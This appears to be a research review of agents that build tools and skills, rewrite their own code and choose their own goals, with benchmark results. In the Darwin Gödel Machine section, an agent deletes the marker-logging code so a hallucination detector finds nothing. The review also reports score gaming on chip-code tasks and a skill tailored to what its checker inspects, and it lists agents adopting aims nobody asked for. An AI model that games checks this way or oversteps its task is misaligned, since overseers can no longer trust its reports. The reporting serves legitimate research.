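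Xia and colleagues also tested the parts of their method on 50 problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without toolmaking, 64% with the initial instructions and 76% when reminders were added. The gain from the reminders is hard to attribute to tools, because the average number of tools per problem rose only from 2.92 to 3.28. The reminders may have led to better tools, as the researchers think, or regular reflection may have helped in other ways. The 12-point gain is also only six problems, and Claude's gain on all 500 problems was much smaller. With toolmaking, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop trying to make tools.

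Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, so it has no library that could grow or level off. The tool counts don't show how often the agent used each tool.

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse in a more recent agent, which operates a desktop computer through a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script in 89 of 105 tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. In one task, it had to find medical records among many image files, so it wrote a tool that combined the images into one picture and inspected them together.

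The agent saved 776 scripts and used 192 of them (24.7%) in at least two separate commands. The rest were one-off code. The 24.7% may overstate reuse, because it could include scripts that were run again only after being fixed.

CUAWright earned 67.9% of the available credit at about a third of the cost of the benchmark's official harness, which earned 62.7% with the same model. It completed 27.6% of tasks in full, almost the same as the harness's 27.3%. When Lu and colleagues told the agent not to create or change files through commands, it earned 55.5% of the credit and completed 15.5% of tasks. This restriction prevented it from saving tools, keeping notes and editing documents directly, so the drop doesn't measure the value of toolmaking alone.

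### Starting with an empty library

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that starts with no tools and keeps the ones it makes. One part of the system searches the tool library and requests any missing tools, another writes those in Python, and a third uses the tools to answer the question. The system works on questions in batches, and after each batch, language models group similar tools and merge each group into one. The system never sees the correct answers and relies heavily on whether a tool runs without an error, which catches crashes but not tools that run and return a wrong number.

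Using Gemini 3 Pro, Yunjue Agent scored 48.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, while Gemini with standard web search and a Python interpreter scored 45.8%. Yunjue Agent also scored higher on the web research questions in DeepSearchQA (73.5% against 56.6%) and the financial questions in FinSearchComp (65.0% against 49.9%). It scored 76.5% on a set of Chinese science questions and 59.7% on a set of Chinese web research questions.

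The researchers used GPT-5 to compare an agent that kept its tools with one that wrote new code each time, on 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The first scored between 47.5% and 51.5%, depending on the batch size, and the second scored 40.0%. Saved tools ran successfully over 99% of the time, compared with 81.8% for new code, and took far fewer tokens per use. But the second agent was a plain model with a Python interpreter, and its lack of Yunjue's separate manager and toolmaker may account for part of the gap.

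Yunjue Agent made only 97 tools for the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. To track whether the library was still growing, Li and colleagues divided the number of tools created so far, $C_t$, by the number of tool calls so far, $U_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{C_t}{U_t}$$

The ratio of tools in the library to total tool calls levelled off after about 1,000 questions, but it is a weak test of whether the library has stopped growing. If a library doubled from 50 to 100 tools while total calls rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the ratio would still fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

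The number of tools is more informative. Growth slowed until the library was close to a stable size, then surged between questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the questions moved from mathematics to social science and other subjects. When the agent took this library to the other four benchmarks, it made 23, 8, 0 and 0 new tools. Without the library, it had made 34, 18, 13 and 16. (The report elsewhere gives 16 instead of 34 for the first benchmark. If 16 is correct, the library didn't reduce toolmaking there.) Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.7 points higher with the library.

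The agent most often used tools that searched the web, fetched the text of a page and evaluated mathematical expressions. Developers usually supply tools like these, which means much of what the agent did was rebuild standard ones.

### Keeping a library usable

A large tool library can make an agent worse. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B a growing set of ready-made tools. Its accuracy fell to 34.5% when it was shown all 240, but stayed at 53.8% or higher when it was given a short list selected for each type of task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise warns that adding tools without validating them can make an agent more brittle.

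Zhang and colleagues chose the short list by removing one tool's output from the record of a finished task and calculating how much less likely the model's answer became:

$$I(s) = L(y \mid h) - L(y \mid h^{-s})$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $h$ is the full record, $h^{-s}$ is the record without the output of tool $s$, and $L$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If a date checker scores near zero across many tasks, the model hardly relies on it and the harness can leave it out. A high score doesn't prove that a tool is good, because a model can rely on a tool that misleads it.

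UCT merges similar tools and discards those that often fail or are rarely used. Shen and colleagues built its library from a large set of questions and tested it on 959 others, using the model Qwen3-VL-235B. Accuracy was 60.2% without the system, 77.3% with tools that had passed testing and review, and 83.2% once UCT had also tidied the library. The test questions favour toolmaking, because the researchers removed those a model could answer from its own knowledge. Accuracy levelled off as the library developed, and the researchers attribute this to the limited variety of problems.

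Of the 207 tools in UCT's library, 93.1% proved useful at least once in the test and 77.1% at least ten times.

A high reuse rate does not necessarily mean that the stored tools help, though. In one run of 150 tasks, *LAGO* (2026), which stores specialised sub-agents rather than plain code, took 84.4% of the sub-agents it used from its library. Removing duplicates cut the library from 123 entries to about 80, and it ended at 86. *LAGO* cautions that the reuse rate measures only how often the system retrieves a stored item, and that the instructions surrounding the item may help more than the item itself.

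Agent S4 builds its own interfaces for operating a computer, and its developers check more directly whether a library is worth keeping. According to *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), they deploy the version of the library that performs best on a set of tasks the toolmaking agent never sees.

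## Whether self-made tools and skills help

In 2026, several groups tested whether agents do better with tools or skills they have written than without them, and the results seem to conflict. Agents did worse with skills they had written in one benchmark, but in another, agents that wrote skills as they worked improved in nearly every field.

### Skills written before the work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 87 professional tasks, such as identifying flood risks from river records. Each task comes with skills that people prepared for that kind of problem, and reviewers reject any skill that gives away the answer. In the June 2026 version, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. On the flood task, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% because the skill named the standard statistical method, while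 agents without the skill had improvised.

With three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The expert-written skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points, and the self-written ones cost between 8.1 and 11.5.

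The agent wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task. One session received the task and its files, with instructions to write skills for this type of work but not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills to help it. When writing the skills, the agent could draw on its model's existing knowledge and the files, but it had no failures or feedback to learn from. The experiment therefore tests how well an agent can write skills from prior knowledge, which is a different ability from learning from experience.

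Li and colleagues audited a few runs with extreme results to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. Claude Code sometimes used up the run writing the skill. One agent made a correct 3D file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

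Other skills contained errors presented as fact. On a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote a script that treated the measurements as millimetres. Both later sessions ran it without questioning it and gave an answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert-written skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to also accept the millimetre reading, so the mistake was more forgivable than it first looked. Even the clearest success was dubious, because the agent had filled the skill with the exact page elements the checker would inspect.

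The audit doesn't fully explain the losses. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about one point of Codex's loss and three of Gemini CLI's. In an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points, so the evidence that they don't help is stronger than the evidence for how much they hurt.

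Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) ran a similar test on investment tasks in *FinSkillBench*. Excluding one model that failed every task, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of attempts. Their average score was 0.371 out of 1, compared with 0.366 without skills, a difference that could easily be chance. The median number of tokens per task doubled, from about 20,000 to 40,000. Expert-written skills raised the score to 0.528, but they included tested programs for the heavy calculations, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the advice alone.

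Better source material didn't help much either. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write skills from code repositories and long documents, using five methods. One fixed agent then attempted related tasks. It solved 13.8% of the repository tasks without skills and between 10.8% and 14.4% with them, depending on the method. On the document tasks, it solved 23.4% without skills and between 21.4% and 25.0% with them.

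### Skills written after feedback

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, ordered roughly from easy to hard. After each task, the agent received feedback from the evaluator and could create or revise skills before starting the next. In the control runs, the agent kept nothing from one task to the next.

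The researchers tested three models in each of five fields, giving 15 pairs of model and field. Agents that kept their experience did better than those that did not in 14 pairs on a normalised reward, which counts only tasks where both versions gave a valid answer, and in 13 pairs when all tasks counted. The average gains were 0.078 and 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These agents kept their conversation and feedback as well as their skills, so either could have produced the gain. Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields with only the conversation and feedback, or plain context. The average normalised reward was 0.469 with nothing carried over, 0.585 with plain context, and 0.582 with plain context and skills. Adding skills to plain context therefore made almost no difference on average. Similarly, memory systems rarely beat plain context in Continual Learning Bench. The experiment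 doesn't show how much skills would help on their own, for instance once the conversation and feedback no longer fit in the context window.

The effect of skills depended on the kind of task, which the average doesn't show. On questions with one exact answer, agents with skills did better than agents with only plain context in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended questions, the agents with plain context did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow a fixed procedure consistently but can also keep it reusing old solutions. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and used them less often.

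The experience an agent learns from matters a great deal. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write skills from records of five earlier runs and varied how many of those runs had succeeded.

| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
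| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

In every row, skills based on successes helped and skills based only on failures did harm. Two of the rows use tasks from SkillsBench, where skills written in advance had lowered scores. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and the selection of tasks differ, but they suggest that the same kind of agent can write a useful skill once it has seen the job done properly. The gains would probably be smaller on new work, because the runs used to write the skills seem to come from the same tasks as the test.

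An agent that writes skills from past runs also needs to know which runs succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2, skills that Gemini CLI wrote from three successful runs and two failed ones led to a pass rate of 74.6% when the runs were labelled as successes or failures, and 40.0% when they weren't.

*EconSkills* (2026) tested skills on new variants of old tasks that require agents to look up economic data on live websites. A skill extracted from earlier work raised the success rate from 41.0% to 49.3%, while the raw record of one matching run cut it to 7.0%. Agents with the raw record stopped after about 8 steps instead of 20, perhaps because they mistook the old answer for the new one. A single old record with no explanation can evidently hurt performance, although plain context did well in ContinualSkillBench, where agents had feedback and a long history.

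### Where toolmaking goes wrong

A failed task alone doesn't show whether the agent made a bad tool or used a good one badly. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems by checking the tools in stages. A model receives only a description of what users need, such as help managing a calendar. It must decide which tools to make and what inputs each takes, and then write the code.

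The first check is whether the tools start and respond. The second compares their interfaces with those of a reference set, which exposes a misread requirement or a badly chosen input. The third runs tests withheld from the model, including invalid and extreme inputs, to find bugs. Finally, a fixed agent attempts real tasks with the new tools and then with the reference tools. If the agent fails with both, the new tools may not be the cause.

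The researchers compared models that wrote everything in one pass to models that had up to ten steps to run and repair their code. All scores are out of 100.

| Check | GPT-5.1, one pass | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one pass | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools start and respond | 75.9 | 94.1 | 14.0 | 97.7 |
| Interfaces match the reference | 68.8 | 86.7 | 11.6 | 91.2 |
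| Tools pass strict tests | 16.1 | 24.6 | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Agent succeeds with the tools | 37.2 | 60.4 | 10.3 | 58.1 |

Most of the tools Gemini wrote in one pass never started, so they could not pass the later checks. Running and repairing the code fixed nearly all of these failures, and task success rose by 23 points for GPT-5.1 and 48 for Gemini. The main remaining weakness was faulty logic. For example, a date checker might have a sensible interface and handle ordinary dates but accept 30 February.

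The strict test scores are uncertain, because the paper's text gives 72.6 for Gemini after repair but its main table gives 25.5. The models are also about a year old, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the scores.

### When a command line is enough

Even a working tool may add little if the agent could have managed without it. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 174 tasks at a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, and varied what the agents could use. In one version, agents had Bash, a standard command line where they could run programs and write new ones, plus a permanent folder for their own tools and encouragement to make and reuse them.

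| What the agent could use | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional work, Opus 4.8 | Professional work, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and ready-made tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash and self-made tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Compared with bash alone, self-made tools changed the score by −1.6 points on the software company tasks (95% interval −3.6 to 0.3) and by −0.2 points on the professional ones (−2.4 to 2.0). These intervals suggest that any benefit is probably small.

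The agents made 75 tools, ran 68 of them at least once and used 42 on a later task. The most popular tool, which extracts text from files, appeared in 254 attempts. But calls to reused tools generally succeeded no more often than newly written code, and in three of the four comparisons the agents with self-made tools used more tokens overall.

Giving the agents the ready-made tools alongside bash didn't help either, which suggests that the quality of the agents' own tools was not the main problem. These models can write most of what they need as they work, so a saved tool spares them from writing it again but rarely lets them do anything new.

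### How a relevant skill does harm

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for cases where a skill made an agent worse. They studied expert-written and public skills rather than self-written ones. For each task, they compared a run of Opus 4.6 using the suspect skill with a run using either no skill or a similar one. A case counted as a failure if only the run with the suspect skill failed. It counted as a loss of efficiency if both runs passed but the suspect skill increased both tokens and time, and more than doubled at least one of them. They confirmed 125 failures and 182 losses of efficiency.

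Only two of the failures came from skills that didn't suit the task. In 82 of them, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required part of the work wrong or leave it out. In one task, the answer had to be net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent with the skill left it as a plain ratio, a hundred times too small. In another, the agent had to make several settings adjustable but left out the choice of model, which the skill's example didn't cover. The most common cause of wasted effort was excessive checking, often because the agent treated a list of optional tests as compulsory.

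Dong and colleagues set out to collect harmful cases, so their total doesn't show how common harm is. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) gives a better idea of how often it occurs. The agent scored lower with a skill than without it in 87 of 947 paired cases (about 9%), though some of those runs broke down for other reasons.

Whether a skill does harm also depends on which agent uses it. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes skills that were tailored to a strong agent and misled weaker ones. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, one such skill lowered GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate from 48.0% to 39.5%, because it left out steps that the strong agent took without being told. Skills adapted to the weaker agents outperformed the originals in all eight combinations tested. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore need to revise skills that worked well before.

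### What could reconcile the results

The successful toolmaking systems usually ran a tool before saving it. A crash or a failed test gives the agent information its model didn't have. Tool-Genesis isolates the benefit of this feedback well because the same models wrote tools with and without it. Written advice is harder to check because the only real test is to try it on a task, which the instructions in SkillsBench didn't allow.

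Feedback on the finished work can reveal errors that a test of the code misses, because a tool can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question. An agent that doesn't know which of its runs succeeded may preserve the mistakes. The most direct evidence for this is the effect of labelling the runs in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

Repeated need matters because a tool takes time to make. If it takes $c$ minutes to make and saves $s$ minutes per use, it saves time overall only if it is used more than $c/s$ times. A checker that takes ten minutes to make and saves two per use starts to save time overall on its sixth use. Yunjue Agent used a small library on thousands of questions, while the agents in SkillsBench wrote new skills for every task. Repetition isn't enough by itself, though, since the agents in the bash study reused many of their tools and gained nothing measurable.

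The choice of baseline may explain more of the disagreement than anything else. On the software company tasks, agents with bash and self-made tools scored more than 20 points higher than agents with only ready-made tools, but agents with bash alone did at least as well as those with both. Without the bash-only comparison, the gain could have been mistaken for a large benefit from toolmaking.

Live-SWE-agent is harder to explain, because it did better than an agent that already had a command line. Its models were older, and software repair may need more specialised tools. An experiment that kept its reminders to reflect but stopped it from saving tools could show how much of the gain came from the tools.

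## Agents that rewrite their own code

Live-SWE-agent added tools to a harness that otherwise stayed the same, and discarded the tools after each problem. But a harness is also a program, so an agent that can repair an online shop's software can also edit its own harness and keep the changes for every later job.

### Product, agent and improver

If the agent at the shop makes the search page faster, it improves the shop's product but not itself. If it then edits its own harness so that it always reruns the tests after a change, the agent itself has improved. It might also change how it looks for weaknesses in its harness, by comparing ten failed jobs instead of studying one. If that makes its later edits to the harness better, the process that improves the agent has improved, and only this last case is recursive self-improvement.

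When a coding agent edits itself, the agent is hard to separate from the process that improves it, because the same program does its usual tasks and rewrites the harness. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a *fixed-improver control*, in which the original version keeps making all the edits while the rest of the system improves. If a system that also revises its improver beats this control, revising the improver helped. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less effort, or a bigger one with the same effort.

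### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that this includes the part that searches for proofs. The idea has stayed theoretical because nobody can prove much about an agent built on a language model. For instance, whether a new search tool helps depends on the model's training and the agent's task.

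Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system changes its own code, runs the changed agent on programming tasks and records the score. This is practical, but it gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement, since a useless change can score well by luck and a good one can score badly.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. That agent uses a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files.

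In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children. An agent's chance is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score between 0 and 1 and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. Among agents without children, one that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. With four children, its chance falls to a fifth of what it was.

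Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request, which produces a child.

The child then attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt 200 in total. About half of the children could still edit code, and all of these joined the archive, even if they scored lower than their parents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

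After 80 rounds, the best agent had ordinary engineering improvements that no person had specified. Its editor could show selected lines and replace an exact piece of text, and the agent tried again if an attempt had changed only test files.

### What the improvement consisted of

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, close to the 51.0% that the best checked open-source agent built by people achieved on the same 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed:

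| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fixed-improver control, the starting agent makes every edit. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require the improver to change. The other 11 and 10 points suggest that the rewritten agents had become better at rewriting, but the evidence is weak because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system, which also had a larger budget. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks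 and cost about $22,000, while each control without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000.

Choosing the agent with the highest of many scores also tends to overstate its ability. On the complete Polyglot benchmark, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the starting agent's stayed about the same, at 14.2%. The rise from 14.2% to 30.7% is therefore the better estimate of the improvement.

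Some of the changes were useful beyond the original set-up. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the harness evolved on SWE-bench raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The harness evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### A perfect score for removing the detector

Zhang and colleagues found one clear case of gaming in a separate experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a fake command and result instead of running anything, and the researchers wanted the system to fix this. They had the software insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool call.

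One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, so the detector found none, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the detector. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more common when the code was visible.

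They inspected the logs of the main coding runs by hand and found no sign of this. o1 could have passed on answers in those runs because it saw the benchmark's private tests when it wrote its requests.

### Does better coding make a better improver?

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that an agent that scores better on coding has also become better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing a harness is a coding task. But deciding what to edit is a different skill, and the system left much of that decision to o1 and a prompt that the agents could not change.

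In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improver editable as well. Their system is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both. They ran it on two tasks far from ordinary coding: predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The improver added a performance tracker and a memory for storing possible explanations for failures.

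The researchers then tested these improvers on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not change itself during those rounds. The table shows the median gain over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The part that does tasks | 0.100 |
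| The improver | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |
| Both parts, from a customised Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 |

This is the best available evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. The evolved improver was better at producing improvements, even in a field where it had no practice. The customised Darwin Gödel Machine had done nearly as well on the two original tasks, but its improver didn't help on the new one. Evidently, an agent can do well at its tasks without being good at making improvements, at least outside coding.

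The zero scores exaggerate the difference, however. The starting grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank with time. When the improvers kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the runs that began with evolved programs reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. In Continual AutoResearch, experience gave agents a similar head start, which also faded by the deadline.

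### Other successors

The *Self-Improving Coding Agent* (SICA, 2025) was developed at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine and also edits its own code, but it always builds each new version from the best agent so far. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, chooses parents using the pooled results of each agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solved 100 of 300, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants solved 160 of 300. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour B, because B and its descendants together solved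 51% of their tasks, compared with 36% for A and its descendants.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that rule and gave agents better evidence for each edit. An agent can compare its logs from two tasks, which helps it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. When it fails a task, it can also study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled that task. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% with no change to the weights. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results show how much a harness can improve a modest model's score, but not that the last agent was better at self-editing than the earlier ones. People devised the new ways of comparing evidence.

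The most careful recent experiment is AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It ran for eight days without human help, rewriting a research agent that improves code for machine learning and other technical problems. Every version of the agent had the same budget per task, so it could score higher only by using the money better. Each version could see one set of scores while it worked, but the system used a hidden set to accept or reject rewrites.

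Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites passed, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. On another set of tasks, writing low-level code for AI chips, the share of attempts in which agents gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Hiding the scores that decide selection may have helped, but the experiment had no comparison to show this.

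Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Throughout the main run, however, the changes were proposed by the engineers' agent, using the stronger model Opus 4.7, and not by the rewritten agent. Producing a better research agent this way is valuable, but the improver stayed fixed, so the result belongs to the middle case in the shop example.

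The researchers tried one of the new agents as the improver. It found further rewrites that passed the test, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better improver than the engineers' agent, and repeating the runs to find out was too expensive.

### AlphaEvolve improves the product

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also combines a language model, automatic scoring and evolution, but it evolves the solution to a problem rather than its own code. To plan a shop's deliveries, it might start with a program that plans routes, ask a model for altered versions, measure how far the vans would drive under each and build on the best ones. After a thousand rounds the routes might be excellent, but AlphaEvolve would be no better at planning anything else.

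People write the evaluator, and it stays fixed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms and hardware designs this way. A better chip or algorithm could in turn speed up AI development, but only if engineers adopted it.

Self-improving agents depend just as heavily on evaluators. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 systems and found that 69% improve against something a machine can easily check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Researchers have made very few attempts in fields that lack such checks, including history and most of law.

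### When the builder writes its own test

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark in which a model must build an agent for a business without being given an evaluator. The agent might, for example, check suppliers' invoices against contracts. The model questions a simulated customer, who reveals details only when asked, and writes the agent. In some runs, it also makes its own test and uses it to improve the agent before handing it over. The researchers then score the finished agent on cases the model never saw.

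Each model built every agent three times, and only the worst of the three results on each case counted. Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest, at 59.1%. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 33.3%, and two smaller models scored zero. The benchmark did not include Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

The improvement step made no detectable difference. Across 252 builds with three models, the average change ranged from a loss of 9.4 points to a gain of 2.9. The margins of error are wide, so a modest benefit is still possible. The largest loss, for Opus 5 in the researchers' own harness, seems to depend heavily on one task. On the strict measure, its overall score fell by 11.0 points when it tried to improve its agents, and about ten of those points came from invoices, where its score fell from 97% to 26%.

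The builders' tests were often too easy. In 65% of the builds where the builder wrote a test, the agent reached a near-perfect score on it, and the median test had only seven or eight cases. Srivastava and colleagues looked more closely at the builds by Opus 4.8 that still had room to improve. Its agents gained an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but 3.2 on the hidden cases. The two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed, but in six of the 24 steps, the builder accepted a change that had no effect on the hidden score.

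Two people attempted each task with Claude Code's help, and the agents they built averaged about 58%, slightly above the 54% for agents that Opus 4.8 built in its successful runs. The people drew out 83% of the requirements from the customer, compared with 65% for the best model.

Self-improvement differs from building an agent for someone else, but it still requires a system to judge whether its changes helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² relied on tests that people had chosen. AppSci-Bench suggests that models a little older than today's best would have progressed more slowly with their own tests.

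### Is the improvement accelerating?

In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making new ones. But they find that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

The newest experiments do not change the judgement about unrestricted improvement. The main Hyperagents experiments kept the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and AIDE² also kept the agent that made the edits unchanged. Some of these limits are deliberate, because they make an experiment safer and easier to interpret.

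Acceleration needs a closer look, because an improver can get better without speeding anything up. Suppose the first generation of an agent gains $g$ points and each later one gains $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ generations, the total gain is

$$g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $g$ is 10 and $r$ is 0.8, the total never reaches 50. The gains grow only if $r$ is above 1. An improver can have an $r$ below 1 even as it gets more skilled, because it makes the easy improvements first and the remaining ones are harder. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review from November, adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking each change may take more resources over time.

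No published result measures $r$ convincingly. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no sign of speeding up, but its improver was fixed, so there was little reason to expect any. Hyperagents compared a starting improver with an evolved one, which is a single step, and its researchers say in a version dated 3 November 2026 that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The survey's judgement therefore still holds for agents that rewrite themselves. The evaluator METR estimates that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but that estimate is about a whole company, where people still direct much of the work.

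A better test would be to freeze improvers from five or six successive generations and give each the same starting agent, budget and unfamiliar tasks. If the later improvers consistently achieved more, the improver would be getting better from one generation to the next. To show acceleration, the experimenters would also have to measure how much time and money each generation took to produce.

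## Agents designed to choose their own goals

Agents that rewrite themselves can change their tools, their instructions and sometimes how they look for improvements, but people still decide what counts as better. Some researchers have tried to give agents part of that decision. How much they give varies widely, and people use "setting its own goals" to mean at least five different things.

### Five things called setting goals

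| What the agent does | At the online shop | What people have already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses steps towards an assigned aim | Asked to fix the leap-year bug, it decides to reproduce the fault first | The aim |
| Chooses from a list | It picks the search page from ten jobs the developers have written down | Every option |
| Invents practice tasks | It writes itself fifty date puzzles to get better at date bugs | Which ability to improve |
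| Invents aims under an open instruction | Told to do whatever seems worthwhile, it writes a history of the returns policy | That it should find something to do |
| Adopts an aim nobody asked for | Asked only to fix the bug, it starts redesigning the staff rota | Nothing about the new aim |

Steps towards an assigned aim don't count as self-chosen goals, but choosing from a list and inventing practice tasks partly do. An agent that picks one of ten listed jobs makes a real choice, but people wrote all the options. An agent that writes date puzzles for practice creates new tasks, but only to improve an ability that someone else selected.

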